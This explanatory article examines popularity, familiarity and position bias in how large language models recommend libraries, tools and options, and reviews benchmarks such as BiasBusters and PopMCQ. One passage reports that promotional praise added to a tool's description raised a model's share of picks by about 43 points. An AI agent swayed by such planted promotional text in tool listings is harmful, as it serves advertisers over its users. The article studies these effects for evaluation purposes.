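# Familiarity and popularity bias in recommendations by large language models

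## What familiarity and popularity bias are

People ask large language models which software library, programming language or cloud service to use. The models often recommend the best-known option, even when nothing in the request favours it. *Popularity bias* is the tendency to favour popular options more than a chosen standard of comparison justifies. *Familiarity bias* is the tendency to favour options because they appeared often in the model's training text, regardless of how well they meet the task's requirements. Familiarity bias may explain popularity bias in a model's answers, but showing that it does requires separate evidence about the cause.

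The Python libraries pandas and Polars are collections of ready-made code that programmers can import instead of writing their own. pandas, which dates from 2010, is the established tool for loading, filtering and summarising tables of data. Polars, from 2020, does much the same job. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models by having them write Python code for several hundred small tasks. pandas appeared in 58% of the tasks and Polars in none. These percentages alone don't show whether the models are biased.

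### How a model arrives at a pick

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or the model's provider controls. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. The *option set* is the set of alternatives open to the model, whether the prompt lists them or the model has to recall them. The model's *pick* is the option it recommends or uses in a given response. Because the draw is random, testers learn little from a single pick, so they repeat the same request many times and count the picks.

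In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) work through a multiple-choice question on which a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. If those figures hold at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature sharpens them to about 0.56, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.08, and doubling it flattens them to about 0.32, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.20. Near zero, the model picks A almost every time. On a single draw, temperature changes how strongly the model favors its most likely option, but not which option that is.

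An open request has no lettered options to choose from, and the model may generate the token that decides its recommendation early, without anyone noticing. For example, a Python program usually opens with lines that begin "import". Once the model generates "pandas" as the next token, it writes the rest of the program to use pandas, because it conditions each new token on what it has already written. A *coding agent*, a model that reads a code repository, edits files, runs commands and installs software, may act on that choice before anyone has looked at it.

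A model will almost inevitably favour some options over others, because equal shares would require equal scores and nothing in training pushes the scores towards equality. *Pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, raises the probability of whichever token came next. Where the text offers no other clue, the best possible prediction reproduces the frequencies in the training data. If four out of five similar passages went on to use pandas, the ideal predictor gives pandas a probability of 0.8. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns this 80:20 split into 94:6, and as the temperature approaches zero, the share for pandas approaches 100%. A majority preference among human writers can therefore become a near-monopoly among a model's picks without any other cause. The open models that Twist and colleagues tested run by default at 0.6 to 0.7 and the closed ones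 at 1.0, and the closed ones used a wider variety of libraries. *Post-training*, the later tuning on instructions, ratings and rewards, then changes the scores again, in ways that outsiders can rarely observe.

Models can favour one option over others even when popularity gives them no reason to. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven recent models to choose at random among options that gave no ground for choosing, such as abstract symbols, directions or the faces of a die. They repeated each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The models still favoured some options, and in the most extreme case one option received 97% of the picks, where an even draw would have given it 25%. A *no-context pick*, meaning what a model chooses when the prompt supplies no reason to prefer one option, is therefore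 never a neutral baseline. If a model favours pandas in such a test, their fame may be the reason, but the model would probably have favoured some option anyway.

### Popularity in the world, familiarity to the model

*Popularity* is how widely people know or use an option. The Python library pandas has more users than Polars, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. In JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results*, 80% of the developers who explore and process data used pandas and 15% used Polars, a ratio of about five to one. The ratio is closer to ten to one for downloads. In late 2026, pepy.tech's *pandas* page showed 708 million downloads over thirty days and its *polars* page showed 72 million, though these counts include automated systems that download a package again each time they test a program. Twist and colleagues found that Polars was gaining stars twice as fast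 as pandas on GitHub, a site where developers share code and mark projects with stars.

*Familiarity* is how often an option appeared in the model's training text. Most companies keep that text secret, so outsiders can usually only estimate familiarity, but the makers of the OLMo models publish all of theirs. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens for mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. The number of mentions had a rank correlation of 0.755 with Wikipedia page views, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. This somewhat overstates the match, because the sample consisted of the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned names of each kind, and much of the correlation comes from the large gap between these groups.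 Among the most-mentioned names alone the correlation fell to 0.41, and among the least-mentioned to 0.10. Page views can therefore be used to distinguish very familiar names from obscure ones, but they are nearly useless for judging which of two obscure options appeared more often in training.

Mozafari and colleagues also asked the models which of two names was more popular, repeating each pair several times, for about 4.8 million prompts in total. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, produced a ranking that correlated with the mention counts at 0.795, slightly more closely than page views did. This is good evidence that exposure in training shapes what a model treats as well known. It is weaker evidence about recommendations, since a model can judge that pandas is famous without picking it for a task.

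For models with secret training data, Abdallah and colleagues use a substitute. They present a name with no question around it and average the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each of its L tokens:

Fam(e) = (1/L) Σ_l log P(t_l | t_1 … t_(l−1))

Across 22 models, this estimate's correlation with Wikipedia page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, with mostly higher values for larger models. The estimate can be too high for names that have other meanings. In the running example, "pandas" is also the plural of a common animal, so a model will assign the word a high probability for reasons unrelated to data tables, while "Polars" is hardly used as an ordinary word. Counting mentions has the same problem, so Mozafari and colleagues first discarded every alias that could refer to something else, such as "us" for the United States.

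Popularity and familiarity diverge mainly over time, because text about a library remains after developers stop using it. pandas had ten years of tutorials, forum answers and published code before Polars existed, and all of that remains when a developer switches to Polars. A model also stops learning at its training cut-off, which Simon Willison, a Python developer commenting in the JetBrains survey, puts a year or two in the past for most AI tools. He expects these tools to favour packages with many existing examples. A library that most projects have abandoned could therefore remain very familiar to a model, and a recommendation of it would show familiarity bias that popularity could not explain.

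### Popularity bias in older recommender systems

Research on popularity bias began with recommender systems, the programs that shops and streaming services use to suggest products and films. These systems learn mostly from records of what people clicked, bought or rated. *Evolution of Popularity Bias* (2022) identifies three sources of the bias. First, some items have larger audiences than others to begin with. Second, a system that learns from clicks tends to rank a much-clicked item above a little-clicked one, even for a user who would like both equally. Third, each new version of the system learns from clicks that the previous version's suggestions produced, so popular items gain more exposure and then more data. Simulations reviewed in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) show this loop making popular items more popular and the rest less so. The bias can be hard to notice when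 recommendations also help niche products. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) describes a field test at a North American retailer where recommendations raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular products more, so overall sales became less varied.

A general-purpose language model has no such log of clicks. Any feedback loop would run more slowly, through published code and text that models helped to write and that later models learn from. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, conclude from the studies they surveyed that language models without further training often show a weaker popularity bias than older recommenders, and that training them on recommendation data can make the bias worse. They also point out that *position bias*, which in a shop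 refers to customers clicking on whatever is at the top, now means that the order of candidates in the prompt can change the model's pick.

### Four standards of comparison

Klimashevskaia and colleagues found no single accepted definition of popularity bias, even among recommender-system researchers. Four standards of comparison matter for language models' recommendations, and each has different requirements.

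*Equal shares among equivalent options* is the strictest. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, apply it to models that choose among interchangeable online services, for instance several that all supply a weather forecast. With K equivalent options, an unbiased model gives each a share of 1/K, and the distance from that ideal is

δ = ½ Σ_i |P_i − 1/K|

where P_i is the share of picks that option i receives. The result is the fraction of all picks that would have to move to another option to even things out. This standard catches any lean at all, towards the famous or the obscure, and so cannot by itself establish that popularity is behind it. It also stands or falls with the equivalence of the options. pandas and Polars overlap a great deal, but few of their users would call them interchangeable.

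When a question has a known right answer, researchers can measure popularity bias without assuming that the options are equivalent. Abdallah and colleagues define the bias as a tendency to select popular options over less popular correct ones. One of their measures is the popularity of the model's pick minus the popularity of the right answer, averaged over many questions. The direction of the errors matters because a model that errs towards obscure options as often as towards famous ones lacks knowledge but doesn't favour popular options. The test cannot detect the bias when the famous option is correct, and choices of software seldom have exactly one correct answer.

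One definition of popularity bias, which Klimashevskaia and colleagues quote from earlier work, uses *real-world usage shares* as the yardstick. Bias occurs when popular items are "recommended even more frequently than their popularity would warrant", so a popular option can be recommended most often without bias, as long as its lead is not exaggerated. They note that the definition does not make clear whether a system that recommends the top item to everybody is biased. Suppose that pandas is the better library for 84% of the people who ask and Polars for the other 16%, and that the request does not reveal which group a person is in. A model that mirrors these shares preserves variety but recommends the right library in only 73% of cases (0.84² + 0.16²), whereas a model that always recommends pandas is right in 84%.

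*Fit to stated requirements* depends on whether each pick suits the task, not on shares. Twist and colleagues apply this standard by giving models projects that need high performance, for which they consider Python a poor choice, and counting how often the models write Python anyway. Several options may suit a task, so a model could pick pandas in every response and still meet the standard. However, somebody has to write down the requirements and judge whether a pick meets them, and experts can disagree about both. Klimashevskaia and colleagues would go further and use the term popularity bias only where the focus on popular items limits a system's value or harms somebody.

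In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 responses, picking pandas in 880 and Polars in 120. The table keeps these shares fixed and changes only the standard, or the question behind it, to show how much depends on that choice.

| Standard | What the tester assumes | pandas share expected | Verdict on a share of 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The libraries are equivalent | 50% | Strong bias: 38% of picks would have to move |
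| Known right answer | The question asks which library's developers wrote it in Rust, a newer programming language (Polars) | 0% | Strong bias: 88% of answers are wrong, all towards the popular option |
| Known right answer | The question asks which library dates from 2010 (pandas) | 100% | Errors in 12% of answers, none towards the popular option |
| Usage shares | The JetBrains survey measures usage | 84% | Slight bias towards the popular option |
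| Usage shares | Downloads from pepy.tech measure usage | 91% | Slight bias against the popular option |
| Fit | The user has one small table to summarise, and either library will do | Any | No fault |
| Fit | The user is extending a program that relies on pandas throughout | Close to 100% | Poor fit in 12% of picks, all towards the less popular option |

The two rows on usage lead to opposite conclusions. The survey's 80% and 15% become 84% and 16% when rescaled to add up to 100%, while the downloads give 91% and 9%. With 1,000 responses, chance alone would rarely produce gaps of three or four percentage points, so both results would appear to be real findings. A tester who chooses the baseline after seeing the counts can get either one.

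### The order of an audit

The best way to check a model's recommendations is to start without context, asking for a recommendation many times and shuffling any options listed in the prompt. This shows which option the model favours and how strongly. Adding *context*, meaning task information such as requirements, existing code or documentation, then shows how much the recommendations change. If a model favours pandas only until the user mentions a reason to use Polars, the bias will affect few users who state their reasons, but it will still affect those who have none to state.

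It is worth looking for the cause only after that, and the cause matters because it determines the remedy. Blankenstein and colleagues observe that shuffling the list deals with position bias, while a preference for a particular option calls for deeper intervention. Judging the harm comes before any correction, because the well-known option is often a sensible default. Evening out the shares at once may replace a harmless lean with recommendations that fit the task less well.

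## Testing a choice among equivalent options

The simplest way to test which option a model picks without context is to use options that all do the same job, because picking each one equally often is then a natural standard. A tester assembles the options, writes requests that favour none of them, and sends each request to the model many times, listing the options in a different order each time. The tester then counts the picks and measures how far each option's share is from equal.

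Blankenstein and colleagues built their BiasBusters benchmark this way from RapidAPI, an online marketplace of services that software can call, for example to get a weather forecast or a translation. For each service, the model reads a short entry with a name, a description and the *parameters*, which are the inputs the service needs, such as a city. To form each group, the researchers started with a general task, collected the services whose entries resembled it most closely, had GPT-4 flag any that could not do it, and checked the results by hand. This produced 10 groups of 5 services. GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests for each group, and the researchers deleted any that suited one provider better than the rest.

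These services are equivalent only in that each can answer every request. They may still differ in speed, price or reliability. If a model picked one weather service over another because it had learned in training that the service was more dependable, the test would count a sensible choice as bias.

### Rotating the list and repeating the request

Models often favour the first option in a list. If the same service always came first, a tester could not tell whether the model favoured the service or its position. Blankenstein and colleagues therefore ran every request five times, moving the top service to the bottom after each run (ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB and so on). Each service comes first once, so a model that always chooses the first option gives every service 20% of its picks.

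Five services can be listed in 120 orders, so using only the five rotations of one list requires far fewer tests. When Blankenstein and colleagues compared rotation with random shuffling on GPT-3.5, no service's share moved by more than about ten percentage points. Rotation still leaves an imbalance. If A is listed first and B second, A comes before B in four of the five rotations. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, adds the five rotations of the reversed list. Across the ten orders, each option appears twice in each position and comes before every other option exactly half the time.

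Each repeat of a question needs a fresh conversation. *B-score* (2025) asks each question 30 times and resets the context after every answer, so that the model cannot see its earlier picks. This is particularly important for agents. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* reports that earlier choices of a tool lead to repeated reuse of it later in the same conversation. Thirty picks from one long conversation may therefore provide little more information than a single pick.

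The wording of the instructions and the version of the model can also affect the results. Blankenstein and colleagues tried three versions of the general instructions that precede a request, and in some groups, changing the wording shifted a large share of the picks to other services. Their first results from DeepSeek were also strangely variable, which they traced to the provider replacing the model between runs without notice.

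### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* between two sets of shares is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The δ defined earlier is this distance measured from equal shares. Suppose that five services receive 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent of the picks. These shares differ from 20% by 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 80, so δ is half of that, or 0.40. Making the shares equal would require moving 40% of all picks from the first service to the last three. The sum is halved because it counts each moved pick twice, once at the service it leaves and once at the service it joins.

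With K options, the distance from equal shares is at most 1 − 1/K, which is 0.80 for five options and 0.50 for two, so scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable. Chance alone also makes shares uneven, so the distance is never quite zero in practice. A model that picks each of five options with equal probability would score, on average, about 0.04 over 500 picks and 0.11 over 50.

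BiasBusters collects 500 responses per group (100 requests in five rotations) at a temperature of 0.5, and repeats the whole exercise three times. The model may reason briefly before it picks. Blankenstein and colleagues then compute one distance for the services and another for the positions in the list, and average the two into a combined score. These are the results for seven models, all from 2025 or earlier:

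| Model | Service score | Position score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

Blankenstein and colleagues take the combined scores to mean that roughly 30 to 40% of the picks would have to move, which sounds moderate. The scale makes them look smaller than they are. A model that picks the same service every time has a service score of 0.80, but rotation carries that service through all five positions equally, so its position score is 0 and its combined score is 0.40. A model that always picks the first entry has a position score of 0.80, a service score of 0, and again 0.40 combined. Either habit,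 followed without exception, puts a model only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini. (The ceiling is 0.50, but it takes a contrived rule to get there, such as using only two of the services and three of the positions.)

Suppose a model picks one favourite service in some responses, takes the first entry in others, and chooses evenly at random in the rest. Its combined score is then 0.4 times the share of non-random responses, so 0.249 corresponds to 62% of responses and 0.377 to 94%. These percentages are only rough, because real models also have second favourites.

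The two separate scores are more useful than their average. DeepSeek's bias is mostly toward position, so shuffling the options would remove much of it. Blankenstein and colleagues propose countering a preference for a particular service by choosing at random among the suitable ones. The bias also varied by type of service. For geocoding, which turns addresses into map coordinates, every model concentrated its picks on one service, and some services were picked up to ten times as often as others. Picks were spread more evenly among services that identify the language of a text. When no service stood out, the models tended to choose by position.

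GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 mostly favoured the same services. This could be because their training text overlaps or because they respond similarly to the same descriptions. Sampling randomness had little effect on the favouritism, as raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2 lowered its combined score only from 0.350 to 0.285.

### When the order of the list decides

Identical entries give the cleanest measure of position bias. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) offered two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of tools with the same listing. The models picked the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of about 72 percentage points.

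*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports a similar test on five newer models. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside software.) When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first-listed tool in 92 to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so every time. Yet in Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral listings, the same model picked the first in only 21%. Because a model's position bias can differ this much between tests, a tester has to rotate the list in every new test rather than measure the bias once and subtract it everywhere.

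Position affects a model's choice most when the model has little other reason to prefer one option. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose among investments with different returns and risks. Moving an investment within the menu changed the value a model attached to it, but this visibly affected the model's choices only when it was nearly indifferent. Position also had little effect on questions with a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four places in a multiple-choice exam, and GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 3.6 percentage points when it answered directly. They found almost no position bias in models that reason at length. This may not hold for equivalent services, where there is no right answer for reasoning to find. Li, Qiao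 and Gao switched extended reasoning off where they could, so their figures may overstate the bias of models that reason before choosing.

Evidence is mixed on whether models favour earlier options in long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that models pick earlier candidates more often as the number of options grows. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models spread their picks almost evenly over randomly ordered lists, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favour the top.

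With rotated lists, a tester can estimate the pull of position and the pull of an option's features together. Li, Qiao and Gao use a formula of the same form as the softmax:

Pr(pick i) = exp(β x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β x_j + γ_j)

Here x_i is 1 if the tool in position i has the feature under test and 0 if not, β is the effect of that feature, and γ_i is the advantage of position i over the last position. A coefficient of c multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by e^c. In a test where two email tools differed in several features at once, with one β for each feature, the coefficient for the first position ranged from 0.71 to 2.46 in the four models with precise estimates. Coming first therefore multiplied a tool's odds by between 2 and 12.

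### Scrambled and swapped descriptions

A high service score shows that a model picks some entries more often than others, but not why. To find out, Blankenstein and colleagues changed one part of the entries at a time, reran the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, and computed the total variation distance between the old and new shares. They replaced names with random 20-character strings, exchanged names within a group, and scrambled the descriptions of the services, of their parameters, or of both. In another variant, they swapped the descriptions of the most-picked and least-picked services.

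Changes to service descriptions had the largest effects. Scrambling the service and parameter descriptions together moved Gemini's selection shares by 0.45 on average. Scrambling only the favourite's description moved them by 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of two services moved them by 0.34. Changes to names had smaller and more erratic effects, and scrambling parameter descriptions alone had the smallest effect. The effects varied widely between groups. In one group the swap reversed the ranking of the two services, while in another it changed almost nothing.

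Replacing every name with gibberish did not consistently even out the shares, as it should have if famous names had attracted the picks. Scrambling the descriptions and parameters removed most of the entries' meaning, but the shares still did not even out. Gemini's distance from equal shares rose to about 0.42, from 0.365 in the main test. Something other than the meaning of the text was influencing the picks, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

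Blankenstein and colleagues also looked for properties that correlated with a high share across all 50 services. The best predictor was how closely a service's description resembled the request, with a correlation of 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Older services had slightly lower shares, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.20 that chance could easily produce in so small a sample. Familiarity bias would predict the opposite, because older services have had more time to appear in training text. Most of these services are obscure, so the results don't rule out familiarity bias among better-known products.

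Parameters affect tool choice more than the scrambling test suggests. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that explains the parameters, whereas Li, Qiao and Gao changed the parameters' names and the way the tool groups them, which shifted picks more than changing the tools' names or descriptions did. In one test, two email tools differed only in the field for the recipient. Renaming it from "to" to "recipient_id" cut a tool's share of picks to between 1 and 10%, while renaming it to "receiver" left the share at 35 to 51%. The more likely explanation is that "recipient_id" suggests an identification number, which the request did not supply. The drop disappeared when both tools carried the same explanation of the field. A preference for the most usual field name is a less likely explanation, because it should have lowered the share in both cases. A seemingly arbitrary preference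 between equivalent tools can thus be a judgement, based on little information, about which one fits the request.

Promotional language in a tool's description also affects how often models choose it. Wang added four kinds of praise to a tool's description, and its share rose by about 43 percentage points. One kind, a claim of popularity such as "popular" among developers of agents, added 16 to 18 points by itself. This effect favours options described as popular, but it comes from the prompt rather than the model's training. To test whether a model favours well-known names themselves, a tester has to give every name the same description or swap the names among the descriptions.

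If a model favors one of several equivalent options, that alone does not prove familiarity bias. More direct evidence requires changing the model's training data. Blankenstein and colleagues attempted this by further training a small model on text about one service.

### Preferences among names, numbers and invented cities

When two options are equally useful, their other properties can still influence a model's choice. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 29 such properties, including length, alphabetical order and popularity, in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. Their items were 200 numbers below 1,000, the 100 most common female and 100 most common male first names in America, and 199 names of fictional cities that Gemini 2.5 Flash made up.

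For each kind of item, each model compared 200 pairs in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question of which item it preferred, for a total of 20,000 comparisons. The *win rate* of a property is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the item with more of that property, so 50% means no preference. The table gives the range of win rates across five models, or four for cities.

| Property | Items | Win rate |
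|---|---|---|
| Larger number | Numbers | 70–79% |
| More common among babies born in 2020 | First names | 65–75% |
| More common among babies born in 2000 | First names | 62–71% |
| More common among babies born in 1980 | First names | 44–54% |
| More common among babies born in 1960 | First names | 34–42% |
| More common in the whole population | First names | 45–52% |
| Begins with a vowel | First names | 60–76% |
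| More soft-sounding letters | First names | 53–62% |
| Longer | Cities | 39–43% |
| Shown first | First names | 51–82% |

Names popular with parents in 2020 were picked more often, names popular in 1960 were picked less often, and the number of living Americans with a name made no difference. Simple familiarity would not predict this pattern, because the names of older generations have had decades longer to accumulate in print. But Blumer and colleagues did not measure how often each name occurs in training text, and all 200 names are common enough to be familiar to any model. The result therefore applies more to choices among several famous options than to a choice between a famous option and an obscure one.

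A win rate can mislead because properties overlap. For example, a fashionable name may also begin with a vowel. To separate these effects, Blumer and colleagues built pairs that differed in one property and matched as closely as possible in the others. In these pairs, popularity among babies born in 2020 still raised a name's chance of winning by 25 to 36 percentage points. Multiples of ten won only 37 to 52% of the ordinary comparisons, but in matched pairs, being a multiple of ten raised a number's chance of winning by 31 to 35 points.

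Blumer and colleagues also simulated a chooser with an arbitrary ranking of the items. In one of three such simulations, the names more common in the whole population won 59% of comparisons, which was statistically significant by the study's test. A model with random favourites can therefore seem to favour popular options by chance, and this is more likely with five services than with 200 names.

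The wording of the question also affected the results. When asked which item it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the name that came first in the alphabet. Other equivalent wordings changed the results for no apparent reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the strongest position bias for first names, choosing the one shown first 82% of the time. GPT-5 Mini had the opposite bias for cities, choosing the one shown first 39% of the time.

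The cities also show what can happen when a model writes the list it later chooses from. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 200 names in themed runs: four based on seasons, then eleven on ranks of nobility, and later eighteen on medieval trades. When Blumer and colleagues had it compare the cities in pairs, cities from some themes won under almost every wording, including mythology, ancient cities and places from the video game *The Sims 4*. Those named after medieval trades and chess lost almost as regularly.

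In Blumer and colleagues' results, the earlier of two cities won 42 to 49% of comparisons, which is not significantly different from half, although their discussion mentions that the model prefers earlier names. Several of the winning themes happen to come late in the list, which could account for the slight lean towards later names.

The winning themes could reflect a preference for familiar names or for short ones, because the win rates by theme do not control for length. Rome, Troy and Atlantis appear in far more text than "Wainwright's Wheel", which appears in almost none. But the names based on trades are also long, and longer city names lost about 60% of their comparisons whatever the theme.

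## Testing a choice where one option is known to be right

When options are equivalent, no pick is wrong, so a test can reveal a preference but not a mistake. Questions with a single correct answer allow a stronger test. The tester keeps the question and correct answer the same and changes only how popular the wrong answers are. If a model makes more errors when the wrong answers are more popular, their popularity probably caused the extra errors. Abdallah and colleagues built PopMCQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, to run this test on a large scale.

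### Six versions of each question

The right answer to one PopMCQ question is Marie de' Medici, the second wife of Henry IV of France. Another option is his first wife, Marguerite of Valois. PopMCQ measures popularity by Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024, scaled so that the most popular of the four options scores 1. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open model, picked Marguerite, who scores 1.00, over Marie, who scores 0.356.

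That error is weak evidence by itself. The model gave Marguerite a probability of 0.276, and an even split would give each option 0.25, so it was close to guessing. It could also have confused the two wives for reasons unrelated to fame. To separate these explanations, a tester needs to repeat the question with other wrong answers and do the same for many other questions.

PopMCQ has 12,210 questions from four existing sets. EntityQuestions supplies 9,584 simple questions about people, places and works. Another 1,050 from Natural Questions and 702 from WebQuestions come from what people type into a search engine, and the 874 from MuSiQue require combining several facts. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, ranging from famous to obscure, and a fixed rule then used page views to choose three of them for each version of the question. The right answers are mostly obscure, and in EntityQuestions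 more than half score below 0.1 for popularity.

Abdallah and colleagues gave all six versions to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They shuffled the four options and took the letter with the highest probability as the model's pick. The table shows the mean accuracy over all models and question sets, where random guessing would score 25%. The last column gives the rank correlation between whether a pick is right and how popular that pick is.

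| Version | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% | −0.29 |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | −0.88 |
| Gradient | Three of high, medium and lower popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% | −0.75 |
| Direct contest | The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | −0.57 |
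| Reverse | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | +0.19 |
| None of the above | The most popular one and the two least popular; "None of the above" is correct | 14.5% | −0.48 |

### Accuracy hardly changes in the open models

If fame misled the models, their accuracy should be lowest in the popular trap and highest in the reverse version. In fact it is about the same in both, and slightly higher in the trap. The overall average also hides large differences between the question sets, which appear when the results for the 22 models are averaged separately for each set:

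| Question set | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 44.9% | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| Natural Questions | 43.4% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| MuSiQue | 35.3% | 36.9% | 36.5% |
| WebQuestions | 46.3% | 42.6% | about 47% |

Only WebQuestions, the smallest set, shows the pattern expected from popularity bias. In EntityQuestions, by far the largest, famous wrong answers made the questions easier. Phi-4's accuracy, for example, rose from 59.4% at baseline to 73.4% in the trap condition.

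Abdallah and colleagues suggest that such gains occur because world-famous names often have little to do with the question and so are easy to rule out. They may be right, but then the versions differ in more than popularity. Elsewhere they argue that plausibility cannot distort the results, since GPT-4o's plausibility ratings for the wrong answers have a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.23 with those answers' page views. A weak correlation across all the candidates doesn't show that the three most popular ones are as plausible as three random ones, and the gains in the trap suggest that they are not.

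The most consistent sign of harm is in the direct contest, where 21 of the 22 models scored below baseline on MuSiQue and the average fell from 35.3% to 32.5%. But the trap contains more famous wrong answers than the direct contest and produced no such fall. The two wrong answers of medium popularity may be more believable.

A flaw in the reverse version could instead hide a real effect. When a question did not have three wrong answers less popular than the right one, Abdallah and colleagues substituted the baseline version. With right answers this obscure, that must have happened often. On MuSiQue, the models' picks in the reverse version were on average 0.026 more popular than the right answer, which would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular option. Comparing the trap with the reverse version therefore understates any effect of fame. Comparing the trap with the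 baseline avoids this problem, because they kept only questions for which they could build both.

### Results that the design guarantees

Abdallah and colleagues base their argument for a strong bias mainly on the correlations. In the trap, however, the right answer is the least popular of the four options, so any wrong choice is a more popular one. The correlation therefore has to be strongly negative, whatever caused the errors.

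A short calculation shows how strongly. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the picks are right, that every right pick is less popular than every wrong one, and that no two popularity scores are equal. The rank correlation is then

ρ = −√(3a(1 − a))

A program that guesses at random has a = 0.25, which gives a correlation of −0.75, and ties among the most popular wrong answers would bring it closer to −1. Gemma-3-1B averaged 25% in the trap, no better than guessing, yet its correlations on the four question sets were between −0.85 and −0.92, about as strong as those of models with far more knowledge.

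The headline figure, that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time, has a similar weakness. It comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one question set, MuSiQue. The average over all models and sets is 53.6%, while random guessing would pick a more popular wrong answer 75% of the time. As defined, the measure counts only picks of the two most popular options, which guessing would choose 50% of the time. But this rate and the accuracy add up to 97% on average, which would leave less than 3% of picks for the third most popular option, even among models that barely beat guessing. The measure more likely counts nearly every wrong answer, perhaps because many scores tie, which would make it nearly the same as the error rate.

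The same problem affects a finding about overconfidence. On MuSiQue, the models gave their picks an average probability of 0.52 to 0.57 regardless of popularity, but picks with a popularity above 0.7 were right only 3.5% of the time. The models were clearly overconfident about these picks, but few right answers in MuSiQue are that popular, so very popular picks were almost bound to have low accuracy.

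### Answers that the models could recall

A model may choose wrongly because it doesn't know the answer, or it may know the answer and still pick a famous name. To tell these cases apart, Abdallah and colleagues first asked five models the MuSiQue questions without options. The models answered 34.9% correctly. On the questions they got right, their accuracy in the trap was 52.0%, and 99.8% of their errors were picks of a more popular option.

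The 99.8% again follows from the design. The 52.0% is more interesting because it means the models often failed to select an answer they had just produced unaided. We can't tell whether the popularity of the wrong answers caused this, because Abdallah and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy on the same questions with less popular wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B's results suggest another cause. It scored 33.5% on the questions it could answer unaided and 33.6% on all of them. Since knowing the answer seems to have made no difference to its choices, the multiple-choice format itself was probably at fault.

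Abdallah and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got wrong in the trap but right in the reverse version. These make up 29% of the errors in the trap, which they take as confirmation that many errors do not come from ignorance. That is fair, but they counted changes in one direction only. Across all models and questions, 14.8% of the answers were wrong in the trap and right in the reverse version, while the overall accuracies imply that the opposite was true of about 20%. Swapping the wrong answers therefore changed many picks, and more of the changed answers were right in the trap than in the reverse version.

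### When no listed answer is right

The models did worst when the correct option was "None of the above", averaging 14.5%, well below chance. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B picked it 3.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6%, although DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered only 31.2% of the baseline questions correctly. These scores seem to reflect each model's tendency to choose or avoid that phrase more than its knowledge.

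Abdallah and colleagues attribute the failures to the appeal of popular names, noting that the most popular name received 34% of the picks and "None of the above" only 11%. A fairer comparison is with the other two names. If popularity made no difference, the three names would split the remaining 89% equally, at about 30% each. The most popular name received only about four percentage points more than that.

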